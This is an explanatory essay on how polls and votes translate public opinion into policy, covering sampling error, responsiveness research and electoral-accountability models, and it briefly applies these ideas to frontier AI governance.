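# Polling and voting as ways of turning public will into policy, and their place in governing frontier AI

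## What is a poll, what is a vote, and how do they differ?

Polls and votes are the two usual ways of finding out, by counting, what a large public wants. In a poll, pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks, and the result binds nobody. Issue polls cover policies, while other polls cover which candidate people will choose. A vote is a formal choice by those entitled to make it. Officials count the votes under a rule fixed in advance, and that rule gives the result an effect, such as putting somebody in office or making a proposal law.

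Polls and votes share the word "poll", which meant the crown of the head, as the historian Jill Lepore explained on WNYC Studios' *Polling & Democracy*. Voters still go "to the polls" to have their heads counted. In practice, polls and votes differ at nearly every step of the count.

| | Poll | Vote for a candidate | Vote on a ballot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A sample, often about a thousand people | Everyone entitled to vote who turns out | Everyone entitled to vote who turns out |
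| Who sets the question | The pollster, or the client who pays | Parties and candidates, by standing | Citizens who gather signatures, or the government |
| When | Whenever somebody pays for it | On dates that the law fixes | On dates that the law fixes |
| Counting | The pollster weights answers so that the sample resembles the population | Each ballot counts once, under the electoral rule | Each ballot counts once, against a set threshold |
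| Binding? | No | Yes: the winner takes office | Yes, unless the law makes it advisory |
| Who can be punished for ignoring it | Nobody, for the poll itself; an officeholder may pay at the next election | Courts can act against officials who refuse to seat the winner | Courts can enforce the measure; voters can remove legislators who undermine it |

### Sampling, weighting and the margin of error

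In a random sample, participants are chosen by chance, and every member of the population has a known probability of being chosen. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the term "microcosm hypothesis" for the underlying assumption that the opinions of a perfectly random sample can stand for those of the whole population, within a margin of error.

A large sample does not make up for a lack of random selection, because adding more people from the same skewed list repeats the same error. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, used to predict presidential elections by mailing mock ballots to millions of people, and it had called five in a row correctly. In 1936 it got the result wrong, while George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley got it right with a fraction of the respondents. Igo's history of the early polling business, *A Gold Mine and a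 Tool for Democracy* (2006), traces the failure to the magazine's use of lists of car and telephone owners, which in 1936 left out much of the poorer half of the country.

When chance does select the sample, the remaining error has a known size:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share who give a particular answer. The formula comes from scoring each respondent 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. One score, drawn at random, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's figure and the population's. Over repeated samples, the figures form roughly a bell curve around the true value, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

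The product p(1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually publish the margin for p = 0.5, the worst case. For 1,000 respondents, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A reported 50% then stands for a range from 46.9% to 53.1%, and if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 19 in 20 such ranges would contain the true figure. The polling firm Gallup reported a survey of 1,008 American adults in 2003 with a margin of ±3 points at 95% confidence. For the 2,051 respondents in a CBS News/YouGov poll of September 2026, the formula gives 2.2 points. That sample is about twice as large, but the margin is less than a point smaller because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size n. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. Population size is not in the formula and matters little if the population is much larger than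 the sample, so a thousand respondents serve about as well for the United States as for Denmark.

Yet a weighted poll of 2,051 people can properly report a margin of 2.5 points. Suppose that adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample of 1,000. The pollster corrects this by counting each young respondent as two people and each older one as 0.89 of a person. The correction works if the young people who answered resemble those who did not, but a fifth of the result now rests on 100 interviews, so chance variation among those 100 matters twice as much. A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish multiplies the variance by n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. This factor, called the design effect, is 1.11 here, so the thousand interviews have the precision of 900 and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 3.3. Real polls weight on several traits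 at once, such as age, sex, education and region, which raises the factor. A factor of about 1.33 raises the margin for 2,051 people from 2.2 points to 2.5, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,540. Firms differ in whether they publish the larger number. Gallup, in the notes to a poll of December 2024, states that its margins include the design effect.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. Question wording can move a result by more than three points, and so can the absence of people who refuse to answer. *Knowing the Public Mind*, Bowman's 2001 survey of the industry, gives refusal rates of 38 to 46% among people whom American pollsters reached by telephone in the 1980s, and of 58% in two studies from the 1990s. Refusal distorted results less than these rates might suggest. When the Pew Research Center compared an ordinary five-day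 survey in 1997 with an eight-week one that persuaded reluctant people to take part, the answers differed significantly on only 5 of 85 questions. But that comparison is old, and response rates have since plummeted, as a 2024 review in The New York Review of Books notes. Many pollsters now use online panels of volunteers, which are not random samples, so the published margin holds only if weighting has removed the difference between volunteers and everybody else.

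### Candidates, measures and advisory votes

Votes also measure public will imperfectly, and the problem is worst when people vote for candidates, because each candidate stands for many policies at once. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues and must choose between parties X and Y. One voter sides with X on the first and second issues, another on the first and third, and another on the second and third. The remaining two side with Y on all three. If everyone votes for the party they agree with more often, X wins by three votes to two, but three of the five voters prefer Y on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, and it means that a fair election can elect a government that a majority disagrees with on every issue.

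An election result may not show which policies voters support, even though newly elected leaders claim a mandate from it. *Quantitative Methods in Politics*, a paper from the New Deal years, mentions the claim that American voters supported President Roosevelt but disliked some of his policies. The paper argues that if this is true, elections measure opinion poorly, though they may still be a good way to choose officials. Pasek (2024), in *Because People Can’t Be Represented If We Don’t Know What They Think*, adds that a result does not even show whether voters wanted the winner or only wanted to keep out the loser.

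A ballot measure puts one proposal directly to voters, so they can accept or reject it separately from other policies. However, they must vote on wording that someone else drafted. The measure is called an initiative if citizens propose it and a referendum if a government does. Switzerland and many American states hold such votes routinely, but the United States has no national version. In the 1930s, campaigners proposed requiring a national referendum before the country entered any foreign war, and Congress never adopted the idea.

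An advisory vote falls between a poll and a binding vote. It is an official vote with a campaign, polling stations and a full count, but the government is free to ignore the result. In 1955 about 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right. Parliament still approved the switch in 1963, and it took effect in 1967. The British referendum of 2016 on leaving the European Union was also not legally binding, but the government treated the result as an instruction and Parliament passed the legislation to carry it out. Advisory votes have no more legal force than polls, but their political weight varies widely, depending on what politicians promised beforehand and how they expect voters to respond afterwards.

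### Gallup's case for polls, and two early replies

Elections are also infrequent. The British writer James Bryce complained in *The American Commonwealth* (1888) that an election could at best test how opinion divided between two or three major parties, and that America already held too many elections to add more. *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), an American Historical Association pamphlet, quotes the passage and notes that Bryce wrote before modern polls existed. George Gallup liked to present his polls as the answer to Bryce. In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), written with Saul Rae, he promised "a continuous chart of the opinions of the man in the street".

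As Igo reconstructs it, Gallup's argument for polling was a democratic one. Between elections, legislators hear from political machines and pressure groups, which Gallup described as "minorities representing themselves as the majority". He argued that a scientific sample bypasses these groups and lets the public speak for itself while an issue is still open. Gallup and Roper both held that polls were even more democratic than elections, because they reached people who never voted. By 1940 an estimated 8 million people received Gallup's reports through their newspapers. Igo is sceptical of how far polling lived up to its democratic promise. Gallup and Roper earned most of their living from market research, newspapers bought the polls as a product, and the pollsters' assumptions about women, workers, immigrants and African Americans affected whom they sought out as "the public".

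Pasek makes a more modest version of this case today. He argues that polls show how different people voted in an election and why, and that they track opinion on issues that arise afterward. He grants that people's answers are often poorly informed, but doubts that leaders would represent the public better by ignoring polls.

In 1948 the polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Truman. The following year Lindsay Rogers, a political scientist at Columbia University, published *The Pollsters*, which History News Network describes as a rebuttal of sorts to Gallup's book. According to Hot Air's *The political scientist who warned us about polls* (2020), Rogers denied that public opinion was a measurable thing like distance or mass, and held that it did not exist apart from the act of measuring it. He also objected on constitutional grounds. The United States has a representative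 government partly to protect minorities from majorities, and Truthdig's *Don’t Hang Your Hat on ‘Public Opinion’ Polls* reproduces a passage in which Rogers accused the pollsters of dismissing that kind of political society "as irrelevant". Neither objection rested on the failed forecast.

Later polling partly supports the first of these objections. In July 2001 Gallup's firm asked Americans whether the government should fund research on embryonic stem cells, and 57% said they did not know enough to answer. Bowman recounts that many pollsters still reported the public's views over the following weeks, as if people had since learned the science. On other subjects, answers have barely changed over half a century. In 1938, 81% of Americans said government should be responsible for medical care for people who could not pay, and in 1991 the figure was 80%. Answers that steady are hard to dismiss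 as products of the interview. Rogers's objection is strongest on unfamiliar and technical questions, where people may have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Even steady answers may be incomplete, though, because policy polls record wishes without the costs and risks attached, as the political scientist Robert Weissberg, whom Bowman also cites, argued. When he polled people in more detail on two popular spending ideas, they were far more sceptical than their first answers suggested.

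The sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948) that adding up individual answers does not yield public opinion, even assuming every answer is valid. In his view, society consists of organised groups such as unions, companies, farmers' associations and churches, with unequal power and unequal interest in any given issue. Opinion forms as these groups clash, and it has an effect only when it reaches the people who must decide. A legislator weighs each view by who holds it, whether they are organised, and whether they will make trouble and remember. A poll does not capture these differences, because it counts an archbishop and an itinerant labourer equally.

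Blumer anticipated the objection that polls predict elections rather well. He replied that voting is itself a mass of separate, equally weighted acts, much like buying toothpaste, so a sample of separate individuals is the right tool for forecasting it. Forecasting elections well does not show that polls can measure public opinion on a bill that voters will never decide. He answered the argument that public opinion ought to be an equal count by calling it a proposal for social reform, not a defence of polling as a method of studying society as it is. He thought a referendum by poll could at best supplement and correct the organised process.

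Blumer's account of how officials experience opinion is persuasive, but it weakens Gallup's case less than he supposed. Gallup's complaint was that organised groups carried too much weight, and a count that ignores their power is useful for that reason. The questions Blumer's account raises about whether people care, and whether they will act and remember, still matter. They concern what political scientists now call salience, or how much an issue weighs with people when they decide how to vote. The percentage in favour of a policy does not, on its own, measure salience.

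### Delegates and trustees

Should a representative obey a poll if it is accurate and people do care about the issue? Edmund Burke made the classic case against obeying public opinion in 1774, long before polling, in a speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament. The other successful candidate had told them that he would follow their instructions. Burke said that a representative owed constituents his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Political theorists still distinguish between delegates, who do what constituents ask, and trustees, who use their own judgement on constituents' behalf.

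A representative who acts as a delegate treats a sound issue poll as close to an order, while one who acts as a trustee treats it as information. The American Historical Association pamphlet of 1946 favors the trustee, and repeats a writer's jibe that if representatives were only delegates, "a roomful of $25-a-week clerks" might as well run the government by adding up referendum results. But it also says Congress should read the polls to learn how much people knew, how strongly they felt and what they were unhappy about. *The Black & White Beans*, a *Time* article from the same decade, likewise accepts that polls could find out what people wanted, and adds that leaders must often tell the public why a popular notion is wrong.

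Burke did not claim to be exempt from voters' judgment at the next election. In 1780 he withdrew from the contest in Bristol, where he faced certain defeat after angering voters by supporting freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics. A trustee may disregard a poll but is still accountable, meaning voters can remove an officeholder for what he or she did.

### Frontier AI, and a claim to test

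Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that changes every few months. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies, most of them American, make the main decisions about what to train, how to test it, when to release it and with what safeguards. Governments set some limits. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a few American states, including California, have passed laws on frontier developers, though the United States has no comprehensive federal statute. Citizens can vote for the legislators who write such laws but not on the companies' decisions, so most of what anyone knows about their wishes on the subject comes from polls.

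The differences between polling and voting make it plausible that polling guides policy while voting, in its ideal form, shapes behaviour. In that form, everyone entitled to vote can do so, ballots count equally and the result takes effect. But a binding ballot measure also makes policy, and polls can change what people do. Pasek points out that supporters who believe their candidate is hopelessly behind, or comfortably ahead, may stop canvassing or stay at home.

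"Shapes behaviour" also has two meanings, which need different evidence. Officeholders may act differently because voters can remove them later. Citizens may learn more about a question, take part more readily or accept an unwelcome outcome more easily when the decision is theirs.

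## How do elected representatives use polls, and does policy follow?

Polls can guide policy only if officeholders consult them before deciding and policy then moves towards what the public wants. American presidents have read private polls since Franklin Roosevelt, and parties in most democracies now pay for their own. But politicians use polls for several purposes, and some of these uses don't change policy.

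### What politicians do with a poll

Polls help politicians choose which issues to take up. *Politicians Don't Pander* (Jacobs and Shapiro, 2000) lists President Clinton's proposal for school uniforms, a minor idea he put forward before the 1996 election, among the decisions that opinion research influenced. Pasek points out that when a government ignores the public, its opponents can use polls to find proposals that might win votes.

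A poll may also decide which side a politician takes. Jacobs and Shapiro cite the minimum wage increase in the summer of 1996 as an important example, and think politicians do this mainly when a presidential election is near. Critics call it pandering. Jacobs and Shapiro find it odd that anyone in a democracy would consider it disreputable to do what the public wants, and note that politicians use the word against rivals who have the public on their side. In 1971, for example, Senator Robert Dole accused Democrats of pandering to Americans' weariness with the Vietnam War.

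Evidence from Germany on both uses is unusually direct because the government had to release opinion research it had commissioned for itself. Hager and Hilbig (2020), in *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?*, compared what cabinet members said in the days just before and just after they received a report. Afterwards, the topics of their speeches matched the report more closely, and their positions moved towards the majority's. The timing makes it hard to attribute these changes to anything except the report, though they are changes in speeches, not laws.

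Politicians often use polls to find the best way to present a position they have already chosen, which Jacobs and Shapiro call "crafted talk". Politicians who want a policy that most voters dislike expect to lose votes at the next election, and they try to limit the loss by changing opinion instead of the policy. Their pollsters test words, symbols and arguments, and the politicians repeat whichever work best. The method is priming, which means drawing attention to one consideration people might use to judge a proposal. Republicans who opposed Clinton's health plan, for instance, talked about "big government" because many Americans were already uneasy about it. Clinton's pollster Dick Morris and the Republican consultant Frank Luntz both admitted using polls to reshape the argument for a programme rather than the programme itself.

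Crafted talk works less well than its users expect. Public support for Clinton's health plan fell by about 20 points between September 1993 and the following summer, despite the White House's research. Opponents had an easier job because they only needed to raise doubts. Jacobs and Shapiro think that messages can change opinion about a specific new proposal but seldom change people's underlying values, such as their attachment to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Crafted talk can still move policy away from public opinion, because politicians who trust their own messages feel freer to disregard the majority. Legislators also tailor their words to individual constituents. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, found that they do not hide their votes from constituents who disagree, but bring up unrelated matters to soften the disagreement, as Chipman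 reported in *Neil Malhotra* (2015). This can persuade voters that a legislator who opposes them is on their side.

Politicians also cite polls to one another as evidence of public support. In 1994 Republican candidates for the House of Representatives ran on a ten-point "Contract with America", and Luntz announced that at least 60% of Americans supported every point. He would not release his survey details, and in 1997 the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that he had broken its code of ethics. Sponsors of AI bills cite surveys for the same purpose. A poll that did not shape a bill may still help the bill pass if it persuades other legislators that a yes vote is politically safe.

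Jacobs and Shapiro conclude that American politicians had come to use polls more to decide how to present policies than to choose them, mainly because politicians want to achieve policy goals as well as be re-elected. The parties have grown further apart since the 1970s, and a member of Congress who moves towards majority opinion risks losing the activists and donors who matter in a primary, the contest for the party's nomination. In 1998 about two-thirds of Americans opposed removing Clinton from office, but House Republicans impeached him even after losing seats that November.

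*Politicians Don't Pander* rests mainly on two episodes, Clinton's health reform and the Republican programme of 1995–96. *Do politicians pander?* (2000), a review of the book, objects that public opinion constrained politicians in these cases more than Jacobs and Shapiro allow. The objection is fair. Neither the White House nor the Republican leadership took its proposals from polls, but both overreached and failed, partly because the public resisted. Politicians who had treated polls as advice on wording realised late how strong that resistance was.

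### Representing the voters of the next election

In the traditional model of representation, candidates make promises, voters choose a candidate, and the winner keeps the promises or answers for breaking them. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this "promissory" representation and distinguishes it from several other forms that political scientists had begun to describe. In one of these, anticipatory representation, officeholders act on what they expect voters to reward or punish at the next election.

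An officeholder who thinks this way uses a poll to forecast how people will feel on election day, perhaps two years off, and whether the issue will still matter to them when they vote. So a politician can sensibly defy a 65% majority that seems likely to fade, and can give way to an angry minority that will remember. Anticipation also gives politicians a reason to try to change the opinions they expect to face, which they can do through crafted talk. Mansbridge argues that anticipatory representation fails tests of accountability designed for promises, because there is no promise to check, and that it needs its own standards.

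In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) reasoned that public opinion can change policy in two ways. Voters can replace officeholders with people who make different policy, or officeholders can sense a change in opinion and adjust before voters punish them. Stimson and his colleagues called the second route rational anticipation and looked for it in the record of American government.

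The three political scientists measured opinion as a single "mood", running from conservative to liberal and built from many polls. Pollsters rarely ask the same question every year, so Stimson's method works with ratios. If 50% gave the liberal answer to a question in 1970 and 55% gave it in 1972, the ratio is 1.1. Averaging such ratios across many repeated questions yields a yearly series even where each question has gaps. To measure policy, they collected indicators for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, including how liberal members' recorded votes were and which way the Court decided. They then modelled each institution's liberalism as depending on its party make-up and the public's recent mood. If mood still predicts policy once party make-up is held constant, turnover between the parties cannot fully explain the link between mood and policy.

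Policy followed mood in all four institutions and in government as a whole. Opinion changed the Senate, whose members serve six-year terms, largely by changing who was elected to it. House members face voters every two years, and they responded more by anticipating the next election. But mood is a very broad measure. A Congress can move left when the country does and still defy large majorities on gun control or trade, so the finding does not contradict Jacobs and Shapiro's list of ignored polls.

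### How closely does policy follow opinion?

Responsiveness is the degree to which policy moves when public opinion moves. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) measured it issue by issue, using survey questions asked of Americans more than once between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion had clearly shifted and checked how policy changed afterward. Where policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Agreement was more common when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so the connection is real but moderate, and Page and Shapiro warned against concluding that responsiveness pervaded American politics.

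Shapiro later wrote *Politicians Don't Pander* with Jacobs, and its claim that responsiveness had declined since then has some support. The political scientist Alan Monroe found that national policy matched what a majority wanted in 63% of cases in 1960–79 and 55% in the years after 1980.

In the states, by contrast, policy has become more responsive to public opinion. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, estimated how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014, separately for economic and social issues. A more liberal public in one year predicted a leftward move in policy afterwards, more strongly on social issues, and the connection grew stronger over the decades. Each year's movement was small, so large changes took many years to build up. Only a fraction of the effect came through changes in which party governed, and Caughey told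 MIT News that they found little evidence of responsiveness through party turnover. Officials who kept their seats apparently adapted. Most of the well-known cases of a state's policy shifting sharply after an election are exceptions. States that allow citizens to put laws on the ballot were no more responsive than states that do not.

### Whose opinion does policy follow?

Political scientists usually write responsiveness as a straight line:

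Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Here Preferences is the share of people who favour a change, Policy is the chance that the change happens, and e covers everything else. The slope β is responsiveness, or how much each extra point of support adds to the chance of change. The constant α is the part of that chance that doesn't depend on public support.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used polls on 1,779 proposed changes in national policy from 1981 to 2002 to estimate how support from different groups related to the chance of adoption within four years. Changes that one in five affluent Americans favoured were adopted about 18% of the time, and those that four in five favoured were adopted about 45% of the time. The chance of adoption therefore rose by an average of 0.45 percentage points for each point of affluent support. It also clearly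 rose with middle-income support when Gilens and Page considered that alone. But when they put affluent opinion and the positions of interest groups into the same model, the coefficient on middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficient on affluent opinion was 0.76. They concluded, as quoted in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies*, that ordinary Americans had a "near-zero" effect on policy.

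The same data do not show that the rich always get their way, although newspapers interpreted the finding that way. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted how often the two income groups had wanted different things. The groups agreed on roughly 90% of the proposals, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against limits on political spending. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time. With only about 180 disagreements, the margin of error is around seven points, so 53% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Wlezien describes the outcome as a coin flip, according to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan.

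Counting how often each group wins can also mislead, because it treats a proposal favoured by 51% of the rich and 49% of the middle as a full disagreement and ignores how strongly either group leans. Even if the two groups often agree, they may not have equal power. If middle-income people get what they want only when richer people want it too, they could stop getting it once the groups' preferences diverge.

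The newest challenge concerns the statistics. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, starts with the problem that middle-income and affluent support for these proposals correlate at 0.94. One group's support therefore predicts about 88% of the variation in the other's, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In his earlier work, Gilens handled this by keeping only proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points. Among those, adoption rose with support from the affluent but hardly at all with support from the poor.

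Enns split these proposals into those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. But at every level of that support, the proposals the affluent liked more had better chances. Those proposals necessarily sit towards the low end of the scale of support among the poor, while the proposals the poor liked more sit towards the high end. Combining the two sets therefore hides the upward trend in each and seems to show no responsiveness to the poor. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

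A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog offered an illustration. Suppose that 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich favour one proposal, and 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich favour another. If officials weigh both groups equally, each proposal has 50% support overall and the same chance of passing. An analyst who looks only at these two proposals will conclude that neither group's support makes a difference, even though officials are listening to both.

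In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, Gelman (2026) asked Enns how much the political conclusion changes, since proposals that the affluent prefer still do better, which sounds much like the original finding. Enns answered that the difference lies in α, not in β, and that officials could hardly be acting on gaps between income groups that they have no data on. This leaves Gelman's question open, because if affluent opinion carried extra weight, proposals that the affluent prefer would be expected to do better at any given level of support among the poor. Enns holds that Gilens's data cannot settle how influence divides between income groups, and he does not claim to have shown that it is equal. When he analysed the public as a whole, policy still followed its preferences after he allowed for the positions of organised interests.

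The data also can't reveal much about billionaires, because the "affluent" in these studies are people at the 90th percentile of income. In 2022 that meant a family income of just over $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Enns describes a study that didn't rely on polls, by Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013). It compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that lower income meant less representation. The claim that ordinary people's opinions count for nothing is now hard to defend, but how much more richer people's opinions count remains open.

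### Why a match does not show that polls caused the policy

All these studies compare opinion with policy, but the two can agree without politicians responding to polls. Leaders may move the public first. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that the content of television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences between surveys. Commentators and experts had strong effects, and popular presidents had some. A popular president who campaigns for a bill may therefore raise support for it and then sign it, so opinion would change before policy. Page and Shapiro judged that opinion affects policy more than the reverse, but the order of events alone cannot rule out that a president caused both changes. A war or a rise in crime may also push voters and legislators the same way at the same time.

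Elections also produce agreement between representatives and their constituents. Voters in a conservative district tend to choose a conservative, who will vote as they wish without consulting a survey. In his work on red and blue states, Gelman found that the differences between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of richer voters more closely than those of poorer ones. Officials in those states could therefore resemble their richer constituents without responding to them in particular.

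The choice of survey questions may also make government look more responsive than it is. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion, so a study built on issue polls will miss any idea that powerful people kept off the agenda. During the health debate of 1993–94, for example, pollsters seldom asked about a single public insurer for everyone, because Congress was never going to pass it.

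Even when public opinion influences policy, representatives may learn of it from letters, public meetings, party workers and neighbours rather than from polls. Caughey and Warshaw's data begin in 1936, when Gallup had only just started polling, and they estimated much of the state-level opinion decades later with statistical models. Officials who followed such opinion at the time must have learned of it in some other way.

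### What happens when legislators receive the numbers

Researchers can isolate a poll's effect on legislators by giving the results to a randomly chosen group of them. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, did this in New Mexico. In the summer of 2008, Governor Bill Richardson called a special session of the state legislature to decide what to do with a budget surplus, and he proposed returning part of it as a tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about the plan and sent a random half of the legislators in their study the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their district.

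This is strong evidence that a poll can change a legislator's vote, but it comes from one issue in one small state. The question was new, the legislators had little idea where their constituents stood, and they received the poll results just before they had to vote.

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021) describes a larger effort with much weaker results. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard that showed opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated contact, only 11%, or about 260 people, opened it. Those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

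The two results are compatible. Butler and Nickerson measured votes on a pending question and gave legislators a single number they needed. Kalla and Porter measured beliefs about familiar issues, on which legislators probably thought they already knew the answer, and left them to look up the data themselves. Timing and novelty seem to matter more than the supply of data, although nobody has tested this by varying those conditions within one experiment.

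Polls could give legislators information they lack. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate their constituents' support for policies on nine issues. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were further off. Because the estimates of true opinion came from statistical models, which can be wrong, the researchers also compared politicians from the same district. Republicans and Democrats gave different answers about the same constituents, so at least some of them were wrong. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were misled by who contacted them, since Republican citizens had recently been more likely to get in touch.

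Pilet and colleagues, in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, later interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most made the same error. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The People Think What I Think*, found a different mistake among unelected people with influence, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, who tend to assume that the public shares their own views, whatever those are.

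Misjudgement on this scale and the evidence that policy follows opinion can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If every legislator overestimates support for conservative policies by ten points, policy will still move left when the public does, but it will stay to the right of where the public wants it. In the equation above, the error changes α but not β.

### What "polling guides policy" can mean

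Policy follows public opinion over years in its broad direction, and more reliably on salient issues. But the evidence is against the stronger claim that officeholders look up what the majority wants and enact it. They misjudge majorities that a published poll would have shown them, most ignored free data on their own districts, and many use polls to sell decisions they have already made. Together, these findings support the looser claim that public opinion guides policy, with polls as one of several ways it reaches officeholders.

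Polls most clearly affect legislators' votes when the issue is new, legislators are unsure what constituents think, and the results arrive before the decision. Polls can also change what ministers talk about and which positions they take in public. But people's answers are least settled on unfamiliar issues, so the polls legislators rely on most may be the least reliable. A poll's influence also depends on whether legislators expect the people it represents to remember the issue when they next vote.

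## How does the prospect of a vote change what officeholders do?

A vote two years away can change what an officeholder does today if she would lose more by being voted out than she gains by ignoring voters now. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the 1970s. Researchers have used term limits, which bar officeholders from seeking re-election, to test whether governors and mayors behave as the models predict.

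### The election as a threat

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagined a politician who profits from public spending, perhaps because overpaid contractors reward the politician with campaign contributions or a later job. Voters all want less spending than the politician does. They cannot write the budget, but they can set a spending limit and vote out anyone who exceeds it. The politician then weighs the extra income from overspending this term against the income from another term.

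The same reasoning applies to any decision on which an officeholder and the voters disagree. Let s be what she gains this term by ignoring them, whether in money or in the satisfaction of enacting a policy she believes in. Let W be how much more another term is worth to her than her best alternative. That term lies in the future, so she discounts it by a factor δ between 0 and 1. Finally, let Δp be the amount by which ignoring voters raises her chance of losing. She complies if

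Δp × δ × W ≥ s

In Barro's model voters always carry out their threat, so Δp is 1. Real officeholders sometimes survive defying voters and sometimes lose after obeying them, so Δp is usually much smaller. Suppose W is 100, δ is 0.9 and s is 20. The next term is then worth 90 to an officeholder today, so obeying voters is the better choice only if defying them on a single decision would raise her chance of defeat by at least 20/90, or about 22 percentage points.

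A higher salary makes office more valuable and so strengthens the threat of being voted out. Barro therefore concluded that the public should pay politicians more than the minimum needed to attract candidates. Longer terms weaken the threat because the punishment comes later. In a final term W is zero, so the threat has no effect unless a pension or a later party appointment depends on good conduct.

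In Barro's model, voters know exactly what the politician did. Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) drops that assumption. Its voters observe only how well off they are at the end of the term, which depends on the officeholder's effort multiplied by luck. They ignore promises, choose a standard, and re-elect her if results meet it.

In Ferejohn's model, the officeholder learns how favorable conditions are before deciding how hard to work. If they are good, she does just enough to meet the voters' standard, and if they are bad, she gives up on reelection and enjoys the office until she loses it. A standard that is too high makes officeholders give up too often, while one that is too low lets them meet it with little effort. In the simplest example, where conditions are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the best standard for voters is one that the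 officeholder tries to meet only half the time. Voters also have less control when there are only two parties, because a defeated party can expect to return as soon as the other is voted out.

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Gieczewski and Li, 2023), a comment on Ferejohn's article of the same title, corrected a flaw in his solution. Ferejohn had voters keep the same standard forever, but they do better by easing it over time. An officeholder who expects an easier standard later has more reason to keep the job, and so works harder early on.

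Ferejohn's most troubling result is that voters lose control of an officeholder when each demands a personal benefit in return for a vote. The officeholder needs only a bare majority, so she serves the voters who demand least. Those left out would do better to ask for slightly less, and voters undercut one another until nobody demands anything and she makes no effort. Voters regain control if they all judge her by a common measure, such as the state of the national economy, though Ferejohn leaves open how they would come to agree on one.

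### Why a large majority can be a weak threat

An issue poll measures how many people favour a policy, but Δp depends on how many would change their vote over it. Suppose an officeholder expects 54% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If her vote share follows a bell curve, she has a 16% chance of finishing below 50%. If she ignores the majority on some issue, she loses the supporters in that majority who would change their vote over it and gains voters in the minority who would switch to her for the same reason. The table uses invented figures, with W, δ and s as before.

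| Poll result | People who change their vote | Net loss of votes | Δp | Expected cost (Δp × 90) | Better choice when s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 20% | 2% of each side | 1.2 points | 0.08 | 7.5 | Ignore the majority |
| 80% to 20% | 5% of each side | 3 points | 0.24 | 22 | Comply |
| 80% to 20% | 2% of the majority, 8% of the minority | None | 0 | 0 | Ignore the majority |
| 55% to 45% | 8% of the majority, 2% of the minority | 3.5 points | 0.29 | 26 | Comply |

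The officeholder can safely ignore an 80% majority if few people let the issue decide their vote, but she has to obey a 55% majority that cares about it. If members of a minority are four times as likely to vote on the issue, they can offset a majority four times their size. Her risk also depends on how safe her seat is. If she expected 65% of the vote instead of 54%, losing 3 points would raise her chance of defeat by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

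An officeholder who disregards a lopsided poll may therefore have read it correctly. To estimate Δp, she needs to know how many people on each side would switch their vote, and few published polls measure that.

### Punishing bad conduct or choosing good people

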